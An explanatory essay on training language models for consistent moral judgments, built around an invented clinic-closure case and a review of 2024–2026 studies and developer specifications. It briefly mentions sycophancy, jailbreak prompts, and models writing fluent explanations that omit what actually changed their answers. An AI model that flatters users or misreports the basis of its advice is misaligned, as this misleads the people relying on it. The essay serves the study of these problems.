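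Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason consistently whether or not a prompt hinted that the user favoured a particular answer. This reduced biased reasoning by 86 percent on tasks the model hadn't trained on. For other kinds of bias, absent from the training data, the average reduction was 37 percent. Since consistency carried over much less strongly to other kinds of alteration, a developer who trained a model on paraphrases would have to test separately whether its moral verdicts also became more consistent when a scenario gave twelve life stories instead of a death toll.

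*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) compared this method of training on answers with training the model's activations to match on the two prompts. Both reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by about the same amount. Training on answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content.

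Neither study used pairs of concrete and abstract moral descriptions, and the method is harder to justify for such pairs. A user's hint usually adds little evidence about the right answer, so the model's answer without the hint is a sensible training target. In the clinic case, the answer to either briefing could be the target. If the developer uses the answer to the briefing that gives only the number, the model learns to respond as if the life stories weren't there. It may then ignore useful practical details in them, such as the bus driver's monthly appointments.

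A developer can reduce this risk by adding pairs that differ in a fact that matters, such as a closure that would cause twelve deaths and one that would cause 1,200. The developer would have to decide where the extra deaths should change the answer, and training would have to reward the change in those cases.

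## Which consistency training should aim for

A developer who rewards a model for treating twelve deaths and 1,200 deaths differently is no longer training it simply to give the same answer every time. Training could aim for at least six kinds of consistency, and the same advice about the clinic can meet some of these standards and fail others.

The differences are clearer in a variant of the case where the second official finds a letter in the council's files. Three years ago, when the council closed a hospital ward, it promised the twelve patients in writing that the clinic would go on treating them. The second official includes this promise in the life stories, while the first, who hasn't seen the letter, still writes "twelve additional deaths". Both briefings are accurate, but only readers of the second learn about the promise.

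To separate the effect of the promise from that of the stories, a tester also needs a bare briefing that mentions the promise and a set of life stories that doesn't. Suppose a model recommends keeping the clinic open at these invented rates:

| | No promise mentioned | Promise mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths only | 40% | 70% |
| Life stories | 60% | 90% |

The two officials' briefings produce a 50-point gap, of which the promise accounts for 30 points and the stories for 20. Whether either part is a fault depends on the target of consistency training.

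| Target | Rule | What the developer rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Equivalent descriptions get the same verdict. | Matching answers to rewritten versions of a case |
| Relevant change | The verdict changes only when a morally relevant fact changes. | Matching answers when only the style differs, and a move in the right direction when a relevant fact differs |
| Stated principles | Verdicts fit the principles the model endorses. | Answers that a grader finds in line with a written set of principles |
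| Scope sensitivity | More deaths count more heavily. | Answers that turn against closure as deaths rise |
| Human match | The model responds to each description as people do. | Answers as frequent as those in a survey |
| Openness | The model tells the user how its verdict depends on the description. | Accurate estimates of what it would have advised after the other briefing |

### The same verdict for equivalent descriptions

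Two officials who ask about the same closure shouldn't get opposite advice because one of them writes better. Training a model to give consistent verdicts also takes little effort, because the developer doesn't need to know the right answer.

The same advantage makes large tests possible. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) added unrelated emotional stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories to 1,000 short moral cases. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then measured the similarity in meaning between the lists produced with and without the distractions. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The models evidently found much the same features despite the distractions.

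However, a high average can hide the loss of one crucial feature. Suppose a model lists eight features of the clinic case, each with a similarity of 0.86, and a distraction then makes it overlook the promise. If that feature's similarity falls to 0.61, the average falls only to 0.83. Kilov and colleagues also warn that a model giving the same template answer to every case would appear perfectly stable. Similarly, the models that gave $5 to every appeal in Raiyan's experiments pass a consistency test because their answers never change.

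In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that language models' moral reasoning was suspiciously uniform. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a stolen-food case and a broken promise. Another model sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with about 20 percent for human adults. The average stage for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

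Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models give logically indistinguishable responses to different problems. Their main evidence is an intraclass correlation above 0.90, a measure of how consistent the stages were across dilemmas. But the version they used ignores any change in stage that all the models share, so the averages for each dilemma are better evidence. More importantly, a stage describes the kind of reasoning in an answer, not the action the model recommends. A model could appeal to human dignity in all six cases, yet recommend stealing the food and advise against breaking the promise. The study therefore shows a uniform style of argument, which is a reason to distrust impressive explanations, but it doesn't show uniform verdicts.

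The promise shows a different problem with aiming for sameness. The two officials' briefings describe the same closure, so a developer who collects pairs of true descriptions of one event might treat them as equivalent. Training would then penalize the whole 50-point gap and teach the model to ignore promises. The rule doesn't require this, because the briefings give different facts, but the developer must first decide which facts matter to apply it correctly.

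### Change only for a relevant reason

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explains in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026) that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary many details, both morally relevant and irrelevant, within the same question.

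They also describe a failure that a test of sameness would miss. A model condemns an unusual sperm donation within a family for reasons that apply to typical cases of incest. Its verdict is consistent with its verdicts on similar-looking cases, but the reasons behind those verdicts may not apply to this one.

For pairs that differ in a relevant fact, such as the promise, one possible loss is:

L = max(0, m − [P(keep | promise) − P(keep | no promise)])

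Here P is the probability that the model recommends keeping the clinic open, and m is the smallest increase in P that the developer wants the promise to cause. If m is 0.2 and the promise raises P from 40 to 45 percent, the loss is 0.15. If P rises from 40 to 70 percent, the loss is zero. The developer has to know which way a promise should push the advice, but not whether the clinic should close. The loss suits cases where the model is undecided, because if P is already 95 percent, it can't rise another 20 points.

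A model also has to notice the relevant fact before it can respond to it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, had people compare six models' answers with human answers. On scenarios from earlier studies, people judged the models at least as good as non-experts, even though the researchers had chosen the best human answer to each scenario. On new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models, including the now old GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. The more recent test with 1,000 cases suggests that newer models handle irrelevant details better, but it measured whether their lists stayed the same, so it would not detect a relevant fact that a model left out every time.

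Noticing the same features doesn't guarantee the same verdict either. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine leading models as agents that had to act or wait. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak and is under instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should intervene at once. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and collected 100 answers to each version. At a fixed severity, changing the paraphrase moved the rate of a given action by up to 99 percentage points. That was the largest gap among 135 sets of paraphrases, so it isn't typical, but it is too large to be due to chance. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios.

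Libert and colleagues measure coherence by four conditions. A verdict should be stable under paraphrase, move in only one direction as severity rises, stay nearly the same across repeated runs, and not favor an option that everyone involved considers worse than another permitted one. They combine the four scores with a geometric mean.

Even this measure gives a high score to a model that always acts. Such a model is perfectly stable and predictable, and it never changes direction, so it satisfies the first three conditions. It fails only in cases where everyone agrees that it should wait. If it gets half of the clear cases wrong and the fourth score is the share of correct answers, the combined score is (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.84. A tester has to report the clear cases separately to catch such a model.

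### Verdicts that fit stated principles

People can predict a model's advice if it follows from principles they can read, and they can object when it departs from those principles. Anthropic's training comes close to this. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, so the written principles directly affect which answers training rewards.

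But a model can't deduce from the constitution what the council should do. The law and policy site Lawfare counts at least fourteen competing values that Claude must weigh, listed in no particular order. According to the news report *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness*, Anthropic writes that it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorising than in its ability to be ethical in a specific context. That puts Anthropic's aim somewhere between following stated principles and responding to relevant facts.

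When a model must weigh several values against each other, almost any verdict can fit at least one of them, so a grader who checks only for that fit will approve both closing the clinic and keeping it open. A stricter principle would settle the case, but it could be a bad one. A model that follows "never close a clinic" will give consistent advice, but it will advise keeping a clinic open even when the money would save thousands of people elsewhere.

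Kasat and colleagues report that some models gave high-minded arguments for choices that fit a lower stage of reasoning, and they call this incoherent. That evidence is weak because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons. Someone can refuse to steal food because the law forbids it or because the owner has a right to it, so the refusal alone doesn't show which stage their reasoning fits. A better test would be to ask the model beforehand how much a council's promise should count.

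### More deaths, more weight

Training for scope sensitivity is simple, because the developer only has to change the number of deaths, and hardly anyone disputes which way the advice should move. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees a particular need for this training. He complains that many ethicists seem unable to multiply, and that ordinary intuition also fails badly where scale matters. He thinks blending everyone's intuitions is better than most alternatives but not good enough when the stakes are very high.

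The target covers only differences in the number of deaths. A model could weigh deaths perfectly and still ignore the promise, because both officials report twelve deaths. The target also doesn't specify how much more each extra death should count. Advice that changes only once deaths reach 10,000 technically satisfies it. Giving the same advice for twelve and thirteen deaths isn't necessarily a fault, since one more death may not be enough to change which option is better.

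The direction in which verdicts move also matters. Libert and colleagues accept a steady move either way as severity rises, because they don't want to assume which action is right. That is reasonable for their purposes, but in the clinic case, a model whose verdicts favored closure more strongly as deaths rose would also meet their condition.

### Answering as people do

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral judgment. Three-quarters compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, often the judgments of volunteers or experts. Only 41 percent tested consistency, and 15 percent asked whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Few of the comparisons were designed to make a model copy people's shifts between descriptions, but a model trained on human answers to each description would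 learn those shifts.

One argument for training a model to match the shift in people's verdicts is that their reactions may contain moral knowledge that nobody has put into a principle. A public body also has some reason to prefer advice that residents would recognise as their own. If 55 percent of people would keep the clinic open after reading the number and 70 percent after reading the stories, the model would be trained to show the same 15-point shift.

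The main objection to training a model to match people's shifts is that it would copy any bias they have towards well-told stories. *Discerning What Matters* makes this objection by comparison with a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, which would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The analogy isn't exact, because mathematicians can prove which answers are mistaken, and nobody can prove which verdicts about the clinic are. But when people change their verdict and only the prose has changed, there is little reason to think that the shift reflects moral knowledge.

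Matching people is hardest when they disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agree with people on dilemmas where people mostly agree, but fail to reflect the range of opinion where people disagree. If residents split evenly over the clinic, a model that reproduced the split would advise half the councils that consulted it to close their clinics and the other half to keep them, even if every case were identical. Libert and colleagues would give such a model their lowest score for predictability. When the public is divided, a model would be more useful if it reported the split and the main reasons on each side.

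### Telling the user what the verdict depends on

Under the last target, a model may be influenced by the life stories as long as it tells the council. It might write, "I lean towards keeping the clinic open, but I would probably have advised closure if I had seen only the number of deaths." The council can then decide whether the stories should count. This target is most useful where people reasonably disagree about what is relevant.

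Training for it requires checking the model's estimates of its own behavior. After the model reads the life stories, the developer asks how likely it would have been to recommend keeping the clinic open if it had read only the number. The developer then measures the true rate in separate sessions with the bare briefing. If the model estimates 55 percent and the true rate is 40 percent, the squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225, and training rewards a smaller error.

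A model's explanation alone would be a poor substitute for this check. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote fluent explanations that left out what had changed their answers. Even accurate disclosure doesn't help when nobody reads an automated system's output, and a busy committee may read only the recommendation. A model can also make its estimates perfectly accurate by giving the same answer every time.

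OpenAI's published rules support something close to openness. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its guidance for models around five values. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means helping people to understand and choose for themselves. A council is in a better position to choose if it learns that the advice it gets depends on how the case is described.

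Other values in the update are closer to the target of relevant change. Minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, so both give a model reason to notice that patients have relied on a promise. A new subsection on considering context is less relevant than its name suggests, because it concerns what conversations and memories reveal about people's intentions and preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in hard cases. An example in which a closure saved no money and killed twelve people would have the same weakness, since nearly every moral view rejects such a closure.

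### The six targets on the clinic

The table applies each target to the invented model, and to a second model that answers "keep it open" whatever the briefing contains.

| Target | Stories added, same facts (40% to 60%) | Stories and promise added (40% to 90%) | Always "keep it open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Fault | Rule doesn't apply, because the facts differ | Passes |
| Relevant change | Fault | 30 points justified by the promise, 20 points a fault | Fails |
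| Stated principles | Fault if the model holds that style shouldn't matter | Partly justified if it holds that promises matter | Passes if its principle is never to close a clinic |
| Scope sensitivity | No objection, since deaths are equal | No objection, since deaths are equal | Fails |
| Human match | Fault if people shift by a different amount | Fault if people shift by a different amount | Fails unless people all agree |
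| Openness | Acceptable if the model reports it | Acceptable if it reports both influences | Passes if it admits that nothing would change its answer |

All of the targets, applied correctly, allow the model to respond to the promise, but they conflict over the stories. The first two require the 20-point shift to disappear, matching people might require the model to keep most of it, and openness allows it if the model gives a warning. A developer can't train for both sameness and a human-like shift on the same pair of briefings, because the two rewards would counteract each other.

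Keeping the promise can also conflict with saving the most lives. Suppose closing the clinic would save thirteen people elsewhere, one more than would die. Scope sensitivity means giving thirteen deaths more weight than twelve, but it doesn't determine whether saving one extra life justifies breaking a promise to twelve people who relied on it. A utilitarian would count the harm of breaking the promise, including the loss of trust in the council, and might still close the clinic. Someone who thinks promises should be kept for their own sake would need a larger benefit to justify closing it.

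Relevant change is the best main target of the six because it combines what is right about two of the others, requiring the same verdict when nothing relevant differs and treating the number of deaths as relevant. Training toward it would correct the model's response to the stories and preserve its response to the promise. Openness is a sensible addition where people disagree about what is relevant. Human judgments can help a developer find facts that the written principles omit, but they shouldn't determine how much good writing changes the verdict.

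### Who decides which differences matter

Training for relevant change requires someone to label which differences are relevant. Paraphrases and the order of the options are easy to label as irrelevant, and the number of deaths is nearly as easy to label as relevant. The promise is only slightly harder, since even a strict utilitarian would agree that it counts somewhat against closure. But philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the twelve victims are already known, and many people disagree about whether a patient's age or past smoking should count. A developer who labels these differences either way takes a side in a moral dispute, possibly without noticing.

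At present, the companies make most of these decisions. OpenAI writes its own Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which other developers and users can direct the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that AI needs a clear public framework and that people should be able to help shape AI. Anthropic asked outsiders to review its constitution. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen named reviewers were Catholic clergymen, one of them a bishop with a background in moral theology. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but complains that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of amending it.

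Outside review doesn't guarantee a wide range of moral views. Lawfare describes the constitution's values as distinctly Western, with their emphasis on privacy, autonomy and individual wellbeing. A council in a place that puts more weight on duties to a community might label some pairs differently. Moral leanings can also enter a model without anyone choosing them. Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *MoReBench* that models favour particular moral theories, including a form of utilitarianism and Kant's theory of duty, which they suggest may be a side effect of common training methods.

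A wrong label has wider consequences than one adviser's mistake. Suppose 300 councils are each considering a closure that would break a promise. If each has its own adviser and one adviser in ten overlooks promises, about 30 councils get bad advice, and they can learn of the mistake from their neighbours. If all 300 use a model whose developer labelled promises as irrelevant detail, they all get bad advice. Neither asking the model again nor testing whether its verdict stays the same across descriptions will reveal the error, because the training has made the model reliably ignore the promise.

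Haas and colleagues therefore argue that models should be able to draw on several sets of moral beliefs and values, especially if the same few commercial models power many applications. They also suggest that developing tests for different cultures may require a global initiative. Snoswell and colleagues want more research on steerability, or how well a user can guide a model towards a different moral outlook without retraining it. Only 13 of the 69 papers they reviewed tested it.

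Steerability would let a developer leave disputed labels out of training. The council could use the kind of fair process that Daniels recommends to decide how much extra weight known victims should get, and put its decision in the model's instructions. The developer would still have to limit what a council could change, because an instruction to disregard how many people die, unlike one to give known victims extra weight, is outside the range of reasonable disagreement.
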